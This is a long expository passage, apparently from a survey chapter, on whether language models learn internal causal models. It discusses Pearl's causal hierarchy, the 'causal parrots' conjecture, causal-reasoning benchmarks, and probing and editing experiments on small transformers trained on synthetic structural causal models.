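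In *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*, Tiehen reconstructs the argument as follows. Deep-learning systems typically learn only from data at the level of association, and such data do not determine the answers at the higher levels. The systems therefore cannot learn those answers unless innate knowledge or a built-in preference for certain solutions supplies what the data lack. Pearl and the science journalist Dana Mackenzie concluded in *The Book of Why* (2018) that deep-learning systems with only such data and no causal model "will never be able to answer questions about interventions".

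The book's main example is a firing squad. A court orders an execution, a captain gives the signal, and two soldiers fire, killing the prisoner. The soldiers fire only on the signal, and either shot is enough to kill. If the first soldier had refused to shoot, the prisoner would still be dead, because the captain gave the signal and the second soldier would still have fired. A network that learned only from records of real executions would predict a living prisoner. In every record where the first soldier did not fire, there had been no signal, so the second soldier did not fire either and the prisoner lived.

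In 2023 Pearl tried this question on ChatGPT and described the result in an interview, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023). The chatbot digressed at first, but after several prompts it explained that the prisoner would still be dead and why. Pearl said he had to reconsider his proof because he had not taken into account that "text may contain information on levels two and three". He added that a network trained on data from actual firing squads could not have understood the question.

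He still denied that ChatGPT has a causal model. He thought it had no structure to fit new knowledge into, so it would need prompting from scratch for a problem about inoculations with the same causal structure. This claim is about behavior in 2023, and it could be refuted if a later model applied the solution from one story to the other.

### Passive data and observational data

Tiehen gives another form of the same reply to Pearl's earlier argument. Nobody can see causation itself in a set of records, but the words "cause" and "would have" are as visible in a text as the word "red". A system that only learns which words go together can therefore learn which answer goes with which causal question.

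This reply relies on the distinction between passive and observational data. Data are passive if the learner had no part in producing them, and observational if nobody intervened on the system they describe. A student who reads the results of a drug trial gets the data passively, but the data are interventional because doctors assigned the drug at random. A meteorologist who chooses which weather stations to consult learns actively from observational data. The causal hierarchy theorem limits what people can conclude from observational data, so that limit does not apply to passive readers of experimental results.

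Suppose a gardener writes that she switched the sprinkler off on 100 randomly chosen mornings and found the ground wet on 27 of them. A network that learns to predict this sentence has received an estimate of an interventional probability. If it also reads that switching off a sprinkler doesn't change the weather, it has received the information that the causal graph has no arrow from the sprinkler to the weather. Text also contains counterfactuals, as in accident reports, and whole SCMs, as in textbooks.

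The theorem still applies to text, but it concerns the people and events that produced the text. We cannot determine from a corpus what the gardener would have written if someone had forced her to begin with a different word, but the corpus can contain what she found out about her sprinkler.

Learning causes from text also means learning the writers' mistakes. A newspaper may report that coffee prolongs life based on a survey in which healthier people happened to drink more of it. That claim is worded like a trial result, so a network that learns both in the same way learns confounded claims along with the facts. People also write about causes more often than they write that two events were unrelated. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, suggest this as one reason GPT models tended to identify causes where there were none.

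Training is no longer entirely passive either, since developers also train chat models on the results of the models' own attempts. Pearl told Mackenzie that such reinforcement learning puts a machine at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program that has tried two moves can compare their effects, but he said that without a causal model it cannot infer anything about a third move or about making both. That is true of a program that stores only an average result for each move. A network might learn something more general, though the rewards alone don't determine whether it does.

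### Causal parrots

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) agree that text contains causal facts but argue that language models merely recite them. Someone can learn that air gets colder with altitude by taking measurements on many mountains or by reading an encyclopedia. In their view, only taking the measurements can lead to what we usually call understanding.

"Causal Parrots" formalizes the idea with a "meta-SCM". The variables of an ordinary structural causal model (SCM) are things like rainfall or income, while a variable of a meta-SCM can be a fact about another SCM. Observing the meta-SCM must be enough to answer questions about interventions in the other SCM.

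Their example starts from a real correlation of 0.79 between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates per 10 million people. Wealth probably raises both. A simplified version flips three fair coins for each country. The first determines whether the country is rich. A rich country eats a lot of chocolate if the second coin lands heads, and has many laureates if the third does. Poor countries eat little chocolate and have few laureates. A quarter of all countries therefore have many laureates. Among countries that eat a lot of chocolate, half do, because all of them are rich. Making a country eat more chocolate would leave its probability of having many laureates at one quarter.

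A meta-SCM could have a single variable whose value is the causal graph of this example. Anyone who observes that value can see that no arrow runs from chocolate to laureates, so intervening on chocolate doesn't affect laureates. Getting the figure of one quarter also requires ordinary data about laureates, which the graph doesn't contain, but it doesn't require an experiment on a country. Text that describes causal graphs can provide the same information as the meta-SCM's variable, and Zečević and colleagues call this a "loop hole" in the causal hierarchy theorem.

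They then conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact was in its training data and giving that answer minimized its training error. They list three steps that a proof would need:

- identify the meta-SCM that generated the causal facts in the training text;
- show that those facts are the best answers according to the training objective;
- show that language models actually give those answers.

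They consider the first two infeasible, or at least extremely difficult, and test only the third. Their experiments therefore measure how often models are right, which is weak evidence about why the models are right.

One experiment used 20 questions about causal chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. A second version added a few solved examples to the prompt.

| Model | Correct, question alone | Correct, with solved examples |
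|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 45% | 100% |
| Luminous | 50% | 75% |
| OPT | 20% | 80% |

Answering "yes" every time would have scored 75%, and Luminous and OPT gave the same answer to every question when given some sets of examples. GPT-4 scored 100% without examples, but its training data might have included an earlier version of the paper, which was already public.

Another result from the same paper counts against the conjecture. Without solved examples, GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, while GPT-3 got none right. The training text almost certainly contained no facts about Quabs. Defenders of the conjecture could reply that it contained the general rule that a cause of a cause is a cause, but a model that applies this rule to new cases is doing more than reciting.

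Zečević and colleagues also built a program that answered causal questions by looking up stored sentences. They took 16,567 pairs of causes and effects from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and turned each into sentences labelled as having the right or wrong causal direction. To decide whether one thing causes another, the program found the most similar stored sentence and copied its label. For instance, it used a sentence about driving and running out of fuel to answer a question about driving style and fuel consumption. The program came closer to the true causal graph than asking GPT-3 directly in some of six small test cases, and did worse in others. A test of this kind therefore could not show whether GPT-3 was itself a lookup program.

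The fact that a language model learned about causes from text is not a good reason to deny that it has a causal model. Most people learned that smoking causes lung cancer by reading or hearing about it. Pearl compared the situation with language models to learning from teachers who never did experiments and got their knowledge from books. Tiehen considers a related objection, named after Ada Lovelace, who wrote that an early computer had "no pretensions to originate anything". The objection is that a language model depends on people who can intervene and imagine, and who then put the results into words. Tiehen accepts this and concludes that Pearl's proposed test, in which a machine answers causal questions about a simple story, is flawed because a model could pass it without grasping interventions or counterfactuals.

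The parrot argument is stronger as a claim about what the network has stored. An almanac contains only the separate facts that someone wrote down, whereas a structural causal model (SCM) with a few equations also yields answers that nobody wrote down. The conjecture implies that language models are like the almanac.

### Whether training resembles an experiment

Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, argues that training does much more than collect statements. He thinks it implements the method of difference, which the philosopher John Stuart Mill described in the nineteenth century. The method compares two cases that differ in one circumstance. If a phenomenon occurs in one case and not in the other, that circumstance is relevant to it. People use this method when they flip switches one at a time in an unfamiliar room to find the one that controls the ceiling light. The method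 works only if everything else that might matter stays the same, a requirement Pietsch calls homogeneity.

In a language model, the circumstances are the earlier tokens and the phenomenon is the next one. Pietsch's example is a training sentence stating that the English word "dog" translates to the German "Hund". Changing "German" to "French" changes the last word to "chien", and changing "dog" to "cat" changes it to "Katze". Changing "word" to "token" makes no difference. A network that ignores "German", or gives weight to "word", will predict some of these sentences badly. Training therefore pushes it to rely on the words that affect the last word.

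This process requires variety. If the only other sentence were one stating that the English token "cat" translates to the French "chat", three words would have changed at once, and there would be no way to tell which of them mattered. Pietsch notes that developers look for text from many domains and usually delete repeated sentences, which makes sense if variety teaches more than repetition.

This is a good account of how a network learns which words help to predict other words, but it doesn't establish whether those words describe causes. Pietsch accepts that the method finds definitional links as well as causal ones. The link between "dog" and "Hund", for example, is a matter of vocabulary. He also says that the structure in text represents the structure of the world only if the corpus is suitable. His conclusion about causes therefore holds only if varied contexts in a corpus can substitute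 for varied circumstances in the world.

One of his examples shows why they often can't. Rain makes a street wet, and the presence of people in raincoats matches the state of the street 95% of the time. A network that gives any weight to raincoats will make mistakes it could avoid by relying on rain alone, so training should lead it to ignore the raincoats. But the argument depends on rain being a perfect predictor, and it would work equally well for a perfect predictor that wasn't a cause. Suppose wet shoes match wet streets every time, while rain matches them only 95% of the time because street cleaners also use water. Training would then lead the network to rely on the shoes and ignore the rain. The direction of causation is also a problem, as it was with the two diaries about rain and wet ground.

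Someone who flips a light switch leaves the other switches alone, but writers don't vary one factor at a time for the readers of a corpus. When one report mentions umbrellas and another doesn't, the weather usually differs too, along with everything that depends on it. If these factors always change together, more reports won't separate them. For training, Pietsch's homogeneity condition requires the earlier tokens to determine at least the probabilities of the next one. Meeting that condition is enough for good prediction, but a causal conclusion about streets would need reports of streets that were alike in every other relevant respect.

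Textual contexts can substitute for real circumstances when someone has varied those circumstances and written down the results. For example, someone on a repair forum may write that a lamp stayed dark after they replaced the fuse but lit up after they replaced the bulb. This post records a use of the method of difference, and a network can learn from it that the bulb was the problem. However, the network learns this from the testimony of the person who did the experiment, as Pearl's 2023 account suggests.

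### What question-answering tests can separate

A correct answer to a causal question can come from recalling a fact, from reasoning with a causal graph in the prompt, or from inferring causes from data. Many tests don't distinguish between these. *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2024) examined 39 datasets and tasks and found that a significant proportion were testing "causal parrots", models that repeat causal facts from their training text.

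The Tübingen collection contains 108 pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, and the task is to say which causes which. *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which GPT models got up to 96% right. Researchers designed the collection for methods that analyze measurements, but the language models saw only the names of the variables. A high score is therefore mostly evidence of what the models remembered.

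Testing models on new text makes recall harder. For *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark CausalProbe-2024 from material that the tested models had almost certainly not seen. The models did significantly worse on it than on older benchmarks. Chi and colleagues conclude that models mainly use causal knowledge stored in their weights ("level-1" reasoning) and lack human-like reasoning ("level-2").

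Scores may also have dropped because the new questions are harder. Scores rose when Chi and colleagues gave the models general knowledge and reminded them of the goal, so some of the errors may have come from missing facts.

CLadder, a benchmark that covers all three of Pearl's levels, puts the relevant information in the question. Kasetty and colleagues break the task into three steps: the model must extract the causal graph from the prompt, find a formula that answers the question, and apply the formula to the numbers. Babu Shrestha, Malberg and Groh (2025), in *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets*, used it to compare graphs that agree with common sense, contradict it, or make no sense at all. The comparison is useful because recall helps with only one kind of graph, as these simple examples illustrate:

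| Statement in the prompt | A model that relies on recall | A model that reasons from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rain causes wet ground. | Usually right | Right |
| Wet ground causes rain. | Usually wrong | Right |
| Zem causes lorp. | Has to guess | Right |

A wrong answer in CLadder may be due to bad arithmetic, so Kasetty and colleagues designed a test without numbers. For example, given that A causes B and B causes C, the model must decide whether A causes a change in C, and the correct answer is yes. The model must then answer again, given that someone has intervened on B. The correct answer is now no, because the intervention cuts the arrow from A to B. The model gets credit only if both answers are right. Otherwise it could misread the graph and still get credit for correctly reporting that an intervention makes no difference in the misread graph.

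One version of the test used random letters as variable names, another used familiar variables from the Tübingen collection, and a third combined those familiar variables in unfamiliar ways. A model that relied on memory should do worst when an intervention cuts a link it knows well. The GPT models did about equally well in all three versions, which is evidence against pure recall. With random letters, the accuracy of the three GPT-4 models ranged from 78% to 100% across graphs and interventions, while LLaMA-2's ranged from 16% to 69%.

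The benchmark Corr2Cause tests whether a model can infer causes from statistical information. The prompt lists which of up to six variables are correlated and which are independent, and the model must work out what follows about causes. Suppose someone tosses two coins, and a bell rings if at least one lands heads. Each coin correlates with the bell, but the coins are independent of each other. If the bell influenced the coins, or if one coin influenced the other through the bell, the coins would be correlated. So both coins must influence the bell, assuming there are no hidden common causes and no influences cancel out exactly. If the list contained only one coin and the bell, their correlation wouldn't show which influenced the other.

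*Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (Vervoort and Nikolaev, 2025) summarizes the original results, in which even GPT-4 did no better than guessing. Models trained further on the task improved only when the variable names and wording resembled the training examples, so they had apparently learned the surface form of the problems.

### One question worked through

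Vervoort and Nikolaev base their own test on neuron diagrams, which the philosopher David Lewis made popular. In such a diagram, neurons can make other neurons fire or prevent them from firing. The researchers turned 25 diagrams into text. One of them has these rules:

- C at time 1 leads to D at time 2, and D leads to E at time 3.
- A at time 1 leads to B at time 2, but only if C is absent at time 1. B also leads to E at time 3.

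Both A and C occur at time 1. The model must decide whether E occurs, and what causes it.

C leads to D, and D leads to E, so E occurs. A is a backup that has no effect on E, because C prevents B. The causes of E are therefore C and D. But under a standard rule, C causes E only if E would not have happened without C. Without C, E would still have happened, because A would have led to B, and B to E. The rule therefore implies that C is not a cause, while nearly everyone judges that it is. Philosophers call this early preemption.

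GPT-4 answered this one correctly. It identified the causes in 13 of the 25 diagrams, up from 1 for the previous version of ChatGPT. In one that it got wrong, A leads to E unless F occurs. C starts a process that would produce F, but also starts a second process that stops the first. GPT-4 correctly concluded that F does not occur, but wrongly concluded that E does not occur either, even though only F could have prevented E.

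That diagram also casts doubt on the chain questions that Zečević and colleagues used. C causes the event that stops F, and the absence of F helps to cause E. If a cause of a cause is always a cause, then C is a cause of E. Most philosophers reject this conclusion because C also created the threat. The right answers in both tests therefore depend partly on human judgments about what counts as a cause.

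All of these scores are out of date, since they come from models from 2024 or earlier. In February 2025, Vervoort and Nikolaev also tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and found that chatbots could already identify causes in cases that philosophers still debate.

The survey by Zhao and colleagues covers questions about particular situations described in text. It reports that advanced models do very well on short counterfactual questions with a single changed premise. In a 2025 evaluation it cites, models did much worse when they had to judge how much each of several causes contributed in a longer text. Those results describe models of the time, and the best models of late 2026 are much stronger. The survey's criticism of the tests depends less on which models are tested. Many tests are multiple-choice, which allows shortcuts, and most score only the final answer.

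### From correct answers to an internal causal model

Correct answers are direct evidence that a model can answer causal questions correctly, and with enough varied questions an examiner can estimate how it will do on similar ones without knowing anything about the network. Vervoort and Nikolaev take this practical view and remain largely agnostic about whether the models "really" reason causally. The claim that a network holds an internal causal model is about how it arrives at its answers, and the same correct answer can come from a stored fact, a general rule or a representation of the system being asked about.

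The usual controls against recall make it harder to tell what correct answers show. CLadder, the intervention test and the neuron diagrams all describe the causal structure in the prompt. A network needs general rules for working with such descriptions, but it doesn't need prior knowledge of the system. The causal model may therefore exist only in the prompt and in what the network computes from it. If the prompt omits the description, the network has to supply the causal structure itself, unless it has memorized the answer.

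A better test would use a familiar system, leave out the graph, and ask about combinations of interventions that nobody has written down. In a system with 20 yes-or-no variables, an examiner who can switch each one on, switch it off or leave it alone has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, interventions to choose from. A model that answered a random sample of these correctly could not have memorized each answer, so it would have to compute them from something more compact that contained much of the same information as an SCM. Passing this test would also meet Pearl's demand that a machine be able to combine interventions.

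An examiner could also add one new fact, such as that someone has disconnected the sprinkler's hose, and check whether the answers about the ground change while those about the clouds stay the same. Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, *METER*, is a small step toward this, as it asks about causes, effects of actions and counterfactuals in the same situation. Correct answers on such tests are unlikely to come from simple recall. But they cannot show which activations represent the hose or the clouds, or whether the model worked out the causal structure in its written reasoning.

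Wrong answers are ambiguous too. A model might represent the sprinkler correctly but make a mistake in multiplication, or answer a question about observation when the examiner meant one about intervention. Either error lowers its score, but neither shows that it lacks an internal causal model. To find out whether it has one, researchers have to examine its activations, which is easiest in small transformers trained on data from SCMs they wrote themselves.

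## Small transformers trained on worlds with known causes

A researcher can invent a small world, write its equations and generate all of a network's training text from them. The researcher then knows both the true causes and exactly what the network was trained on. If the answer to a question was never in the training text, the network cannot have memorized it. The researcher can also check any equations found in the network's activations against the originals.

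### A class of 59,049 worlds

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, built structural causal models (SCMs) with four variables, V₁ to V₄. Arrows can run only from a lower number to a higher one. Each variable is a constant, plus a weighted sum of the earlier variables, plus noise:

Vⱼ = wⱼⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼVᵢ + Uⱼ

The sum runs over all i below j. Every constant and every weight is −1, 0 or 1, and a weight of 0 means there is no arrow. With four constants and six weights, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such SCMs, and Butkus and Kriegeskorte used all of them. The noise terms are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.3.

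Each SCM has an arbitrary four-letter name, such as ARTQ. The training text consists of two kinds of strings in an invented language:

- A data string gives the name, up to two interventions, and the values that the variables took in one noisy run. The word "DO" marks each intervention.
- An inference string gives the name, one or two observations, up to two interventions, and the correct counterfactual answer, which is a mean and a standard deviation for each variable.

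A 12-layer transformer learned to predict the next token in these strings. For 1,000 randomly chosen structural causal models (SCMs), its training data included only data strings, with no counterfactual answers.

### One query worked through

Suppose one of the 1,000 SCMs has these equations:

- V₁ = U₁
- V₂ = V₁ + U₂
- V₃ = 1 + V₂ + U₃
- V₄ = V₁ − V₃ + U₄

The query states that V₁ was 2.0 and V₂ was 2.5, and asks what would have happened if someone had set V₁ to −1.0. The answer takes the three steps from the sprinkler example:

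1. *Abduction* infers the noise from the observations. V₂ was 0.5 higher than V₁, so U₂ = 0.5. The observations give no information about U₃ and U₄, whose means stay at 0.
2. *Intervention* replaces the first equation with V₁ = −1.0.
3. *Prediction* runs the remaining equations with the inferred noise. V₂ would have been −1.0 + 0.5 = −0.5. V₃ would have been 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. V₄ would have been −1.0 − 0.5 = −1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, because it depends on two unknown noise terms.

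A network that skipped the first step would answer −1.0 for V₂, and one that skipped the second would answer 2.5. In the experiment, such errors would usually be larger. Butkus and Kriegeskorte drew the observed values evenly from −5 to 5, so the noise needed to produce them is often many times its usual size.

### Answers that the training text did not contain

On the 1,000 SCMs, the network's means were off by 0.016 on average. A baseline that gives every query the same average answer was off by 2.24. For the SCMs that had both kinds of strings, the network's error was 0.017, so withholding the answers made no visible difference. Because numbers in the language have one decimal place, most answers must have been exactly right.

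Butkus (2025) explains in a thread about the paper that the network must have learned a general procedure for counterfactuals from the other SCMs, learned the equations of the 1,000 from their data strings, and combined the two. This result is a counterexample to the "causal parrots" conjecture, at least as a general claim about next-token training, because the network had no answers about these SCMs to recite.

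Even for the other SCMs, memorizing a list of answers would not have helped much. Each query has one observation and one intervention, each on any of four variables and at any of 101 values, which gives about 163,000 queries per SCM, or 9.6 billion in all. The network trained on only about 174 million inference strings. The equations of all the SCMs amount to just 590,490 small numbers.

The test is also easier than it may sound because the network had full training on 58,049 of the 59,049 possible SCMs, including some that differ from a withheld one by a single weight. It had to work out which member of a familiar class each name referred to, which is much easier than discovering the equations of an unfamiliar kind of system.

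The class also leaves little causal structure to discover. The order of the variables is fixed and there are no hidden confounders, so observational data alone would determine every weight. The result therefore does not contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, which concerns what one can infer from data without such assumptions. However, nobody gave the network these assumptions, so it had to learn them from the strings.

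### Reading the equations and overwriting one

To look for the SCM inside the network, Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained linear decoders, simple formulas that predict one of the SCM's weights from the activations in one layer. They used the activations at the last letter of the name, before the network had processed any of the query. On SCMs that the decoders had not trained on, accuracy for many weights rose above the 33% expected from random guessing from about layer 5. In layer 7, it ranged from 45% for the arrow from V₁ to V₄ to 100% for the constant of V₁.

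So four arbitrary letters are enough to produce activations that carry information about the equations. But the decoders missed much of the information the network must have used to answer so accurately. The network may store some of the weights in a form that a linear decoder cannot recover, or retrieve them only after processing the query.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte also changed this information to test whether the network uses it. In their example, the query about ARTQ gives V₁ = −0.8 and V₄ = −0.3 and sets V₃ to 0.9. ARTQ has no arrow from V₁ to V₂. They gradually adjusted the activations in layer 3 until the decoded weight for that arrow was 1 instead of 0, and then let the network answer. Its answers changed to match the altered SCM. This prediction is fairly specific because V₁ and V₃ must keep their values in either SCM, while the other variables can change.

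The "parasite features" described earlier are a reason for caution with any such edit. Those false matches came from searches that chose a map because swapping activations through it gave the predicted outputs. Here the decoder was trained only to read the weights, without using the network's answers, so the agreement with the altered SCM is better evidence. The choice of layer is a weakness, because in layer 3 the decoder identified this weight in only 40% of new SCMs, and one successful edit cannot show how reliably the method works at that accuracy.

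Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that statistical prediction may be enough for internal causal models to emerge. The conclusion seems right for this network. Its activations at least partly represent what causes what in a world outside it, and its answers depend on that representation.

### Working out the rule from the prompt

That network had stored its SCMs in its weights. In *Counterfactual Reasoning* (Miller, Schölkopf and Guo, 2025), the transformer has to infer the causal relation from the prompt. In a simple version of the task, the prompt contains several pairs (x, y) produced by y = θx + u, where θ is the same throughout the prompt and the noise u differs from pair to pair. The transformer then has to predict what y would have been in one of those pairs if x had been different.

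Suppose the pairs suggest that θ = 3, and the chosen pair is x = 2, y = 7. The noise was 7 − 3 × 2 = 1, so if x had been 3, y would have been 3 × 3 + 1 = 10. We can also skip computing the noise and add θ times the change in x to the observed y, which gives 7 + 3 × 1 = 10. Miller and colleagues show that, for a broad class of functions, counterfactual reasoning reduces to a transformation of the observations in the prompt.

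Transformers learned the task, and did better with more layers and more varied training data. Miller and colleagues found that the activations represent the hidden quantity (θ in this example) linearly. They also identified attention heads, which they call "noise abduction heads", that are central to carrying over the noise. Transformers could also do the task on sequences that follow noisy differential equations.

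Recall does not help here if θ changes from prompt to prompt, but the task fixes in advance that x causes y. If y had caused x, the same pairs of numbers could have appeared in the prompt, but the right answer would have been 7, because changing an effect does not change its cause. The network could learn which causal direction applies only because its training included the correct counterfactual values.

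### Records without interventions

In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 networks without such help. Each network had only 4,051 weights and was trained on text about a common cause and its two effects. Each variable is either plus or minus. The cause is plus half the time, and each effect matches it with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on which of three contexts the text is in. Each context has its own three symbols, which appear in random order, so position doesn't indicate which variable is the cause.

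Suppose each effect matches the cause with probability 0.8, and both effects are plus. Each one multiplies the odds that the cause is plus by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. Together they raise the odds from even to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. If the effects disagree, they cancel out. In one context, the researchers withheld all training on inferring the cause from both effects. The networks still inferred it, although they were somewhat underconfident when the effects agreed.

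One direction in the networks' activations indicates whether the evidence so far favors plus or minus. When Mohammadpour and Franke shifted the activations along this direction, the predictions for the cause and for the effect still to come both changed, and remained related as Bayes's rule requires. By the tests for representation and use, these networks therefore represent a hidden variable and rely on it.

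Yet they cannot have learned that this variable is the cause. A chain in which the first effect causes this variable, which then causes the second effect, would produce text with exactly the same probabilities. The two graphs differ only under intervention. If somebody sets the first effect to plus, the variable is plus with probability 0.5 under the original graph and 0.8 under the chain. The text contains no interventions, so it gives no reason to prefer either graph. Mohammadpour and Franke acknowledge this limit and distinguish causation within the model from causation behind the data. A successful edit to the activations is evidence of causation within the model, and it can succeed even where the causation behind the data is undetermined.

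Marking the interventions changes which predictions minimize the loss. In the diary that lists wet ground before rain, a perfect predictor gives rain a probability of 0.66 after "wet". If the diary also marked the mornings when someone had hosed the ground, rain would follow on only 30% of them, and a predictor that still gave 0.66 would be less accurate. In the strings about ARTQ and the rest, "DO" marks the interventions, so a model that gets the direction of causation wrong predicts the next token less well.

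*CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) again uses purely observational training text, and reordering the tokens cannot remove the difficulty. Its worlds have a fixed causal graph. Each variable gets a value from its direct causes, and the value then changes sign with a set probability, such as 10%. Arpit tests whether a network can give the value that the direct causes imply, before any change of sign, when its input also includes other variables.

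Suppose the direct causes imply 2, and a later variable copies whatever value was recorded, with its own 10% chance of changing sign. If that later variable shows −2, one of the two signs must have changed, and both explanations are equally likely. The best prediction of the recorded value is then 0, halfway between 2 and −2. A predictor that ignored the later variable would say 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6. Averaged over all cases, the two compare as follows:

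| | Squared error against the recorded value | Squared error against the value the causes imply |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor that uses the effect | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Predictor that ignores the effect | 1.44 | 0.16 |

Training rewards the predictor with the lower figure in the first column. Arpit proves that this conflict arises whenever effects can come before the variable being predicted. Putting causes first in the training text avoids rewarding the network for using effects, but it doesn't teach the network to ignore effects when they appear later.

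A model can validly predict a variable from its effects, just as doctors infer diseases from symptoms. The prediction is misleading only if someone takes it as what the causes alone would produce. Arpit's remedy is to train on altered copies of each sample, in which the direct causes keep their values while the other variables change. The trainer has to know which variables are the direct causes to make these copies, so the causal knowledge in these worlds comes from the trainer.

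### When observations and interventions disagree

If a text contains both kinds of evidence, a network also has to weight them correctly. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, tested this in worlds where the two point in opposite directions, a form of Simpson's paradox. Each world has 5 to 12 variables. A hidden confounder pushes X and Y in opposite directions, while X itself raises Y. In all 50 test worlds, Y tends to be lower when X is higher, even though increasing X raises Y.

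The prompt contains a few records from a world and a request for Y after someone sets X to a particular value. Xun used five values of X between −1 and 1 and fitted a straight line to the answers. A clearly rising line counts as a hit, a clearly falling one as a reversal, and anything in between as flat.

Xun used the same procedure to train three networks, each with about 26 million weights, to answer questions about interventions. The networks differed in the kind of records that came before the question, in both training and testing.

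| Records in the prompt | Hits | Flat | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and interventions on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions on X only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

A handful of observations cannot reveal a hidden confounder, so the first row does not show a failure of reasoning. Most pairs of variables in the training worlds were not confounded in this way, so following the correlation was usually right. Answers in this setting did not improve when Xun raised the share of interventional samples in training from 0 to 100%. They depended more strongly on X, but still in the wrong direction.

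The second row is more surprising, since these prompts also contained two interventions on X. Xun tried several changes to the prompt without retraining the network:

- Adding two more interventions made no difference. The counts stayed at 18, 13 and 19.
- Deleting the observations gave hits in 7 of 9 worlds. The average slope was 0.56 of the true one, about the same as for the interventions-only network in those worlds, whereas with the observations it had been −0.09 across the 50.
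- With four interventions and one, two or four observations, the hits in 37 worlds fell from 31 to 22 to 17, and the reversals rose from 1 to 3 to 11.
- Replacing the numbers in the observations with zeros gave 25 hits in 33 worlds, compared with 16 for the real numbers. So the numbers mattered, and the mere presence of extra records did not explain the effect.

Xun also copied activations from runs with zeros into runs with real observations. Copying them at the observation positions in the second and third layers restored the slope almost completely. Evidently, the network could use interventions, but the observations in the prompt prevented it.

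Whether this was unreasonable depends on the worlds the network had trained on. Giving the observations some weight makes sense if correlations are usually a good guide and the interventions are few and noisy. Xun chose the test worlds because that policy fails in them. Still, somebody who understood the difference would notice that interventions on X bear directly on a question about setting X. They would also treat the disagreement as a sign of a confounder, and the network's answers give no hint that it did either.

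### Noise and the sign of the effect

Each interventional record is one noisy run, so some reversals happen by chance. Xun found by simulation that a perfect straight-line fit to four records gets the sign wrong in 26% of worlds. For the main results, Xun asked every question with eight fresh sets of records and averaged the answers, which lowers this error rate to 9%, or four or five worlds in 50. The interventions-only network's four reversals are what a perfect fit would produce, but the counts of 19 and 29 are far above that.

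The 41 hits need a different correction. The effect of X on Y was positive in every training and test world, so a network that always answered "more X, more Y" would have scored 50 out of 50. Xun found the problem by testing the networks on 50 worlds from the CLadder benchmark, 27 of which have negative effects. The interventions-only network got the sign wrong in 24 of those 27, and the mixed network in 25.

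Xun then retrained both networks with positive and negative effects in random order. In worlds like those it had trained on, the interventions-only network now followed the evidence, and its slope averaged 0.74 of the true one. The mixed network barely responded to X (−0.06). This is better evidence that a network can learn direction from interventions than the original 41 hits were, and it supports the finding that observations interfere. But the lean towards positive answers remained on CLadder, and Xun could not explain it.

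A larger pair of networks, with 0.93 billion weights, showed the same contrast. The network trained on mixed records had 14 reversals in 44 usable results, compared with 3 in 50 for the one trained only on interventions. But the larger interventions-only network scored just 14 hits and gave flat answers in 33 worlds. Xun could not tell whether the training was too short or the settings were wrong, so these runs provide little evidence about how size affects causal ability.

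### Learning to experiment by imitation

In all of these studies, the network is given its evidence. In an earlier paper, *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a network could learn to collect its own. Their transformer-based agent imitated recordings of an expert in worlds with five variables, A to E, and a new causal graph in every episode. The expert first intervened on each variable and noted the effects, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible.

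In the recordings, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test worlds, the strongest influence on E ran through D, and the agent had to maximize E. The agent experimented, found the new connection and used it to earn close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the optimal ones more often than they matched simpler rules, such as following correlations or repeating the intervention that had given the highest value. To succeed, the agent needed to intervene during the test rather than only watch.

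Unlike the expert in the prize-and-frog game, this expert learned everything it knew about a world from experiments included in the recordings, so an imitator that repeats the experiments gets the same information.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. In a game described in words, objects differ in color, shape and texture, and the winning object is the one that is unique in one of these features. Players aren't told which feature decides the game, but they can first alter objects to find out. The prompt contained four sample games in which the deciding feature was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could then play a game decided by the third feature, but only if the samples included explanations or written reasoning.

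Explanations could even make up for confounded training data. In another version of the experiment, the winning object was unique in color, shape and texture at once, so agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape when a different object was unique in each feature, and the same held for color and texture. This may be the part of the study most relevant to large language models, because ordinary text is full of explanations.

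The agent learned a method for finding causes from the recordings, rather than a model of any particular system. It has to build a model of each new world from its own experiments. Lampinen and colleagues add that their graphs were small and had no loops, that the choice of experiments was narrow, and that active learning can still be much more effective than learning from recordings.

### From invented worlds to ordinary text

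One network with a working internal causal model is enough to refute the claim that next-token training can never produce one. It does not show how often training on ordinary prose produces one, and the invented worlds made a causal model easier to learn in ways that ordinary prose does not.

The interventions were labeled. Prose sometimes labels interventions too, with phrases such as "we randomly assigned" or "after I replaced the fuse", but writers often leave these out, as in the newspaper claim about coffee and long life. Xun's results suggest that labels may not be enough, because the observations often determined the answer even though each record in those prompts was marked as an observation or an intervention.

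The training text was also unusually thorough. Over the course of training, each of the 59,049 SCMs had about 3,000 data strings, which all used the same four variable names and reported true values. Of these SCMs, 98% also had about 3,000 fully worked counterfactual answers each. An ordinary corpus may discuss garden sprinklers many times, but it describes them in different ways and leaves out most of the relevant circumstances.

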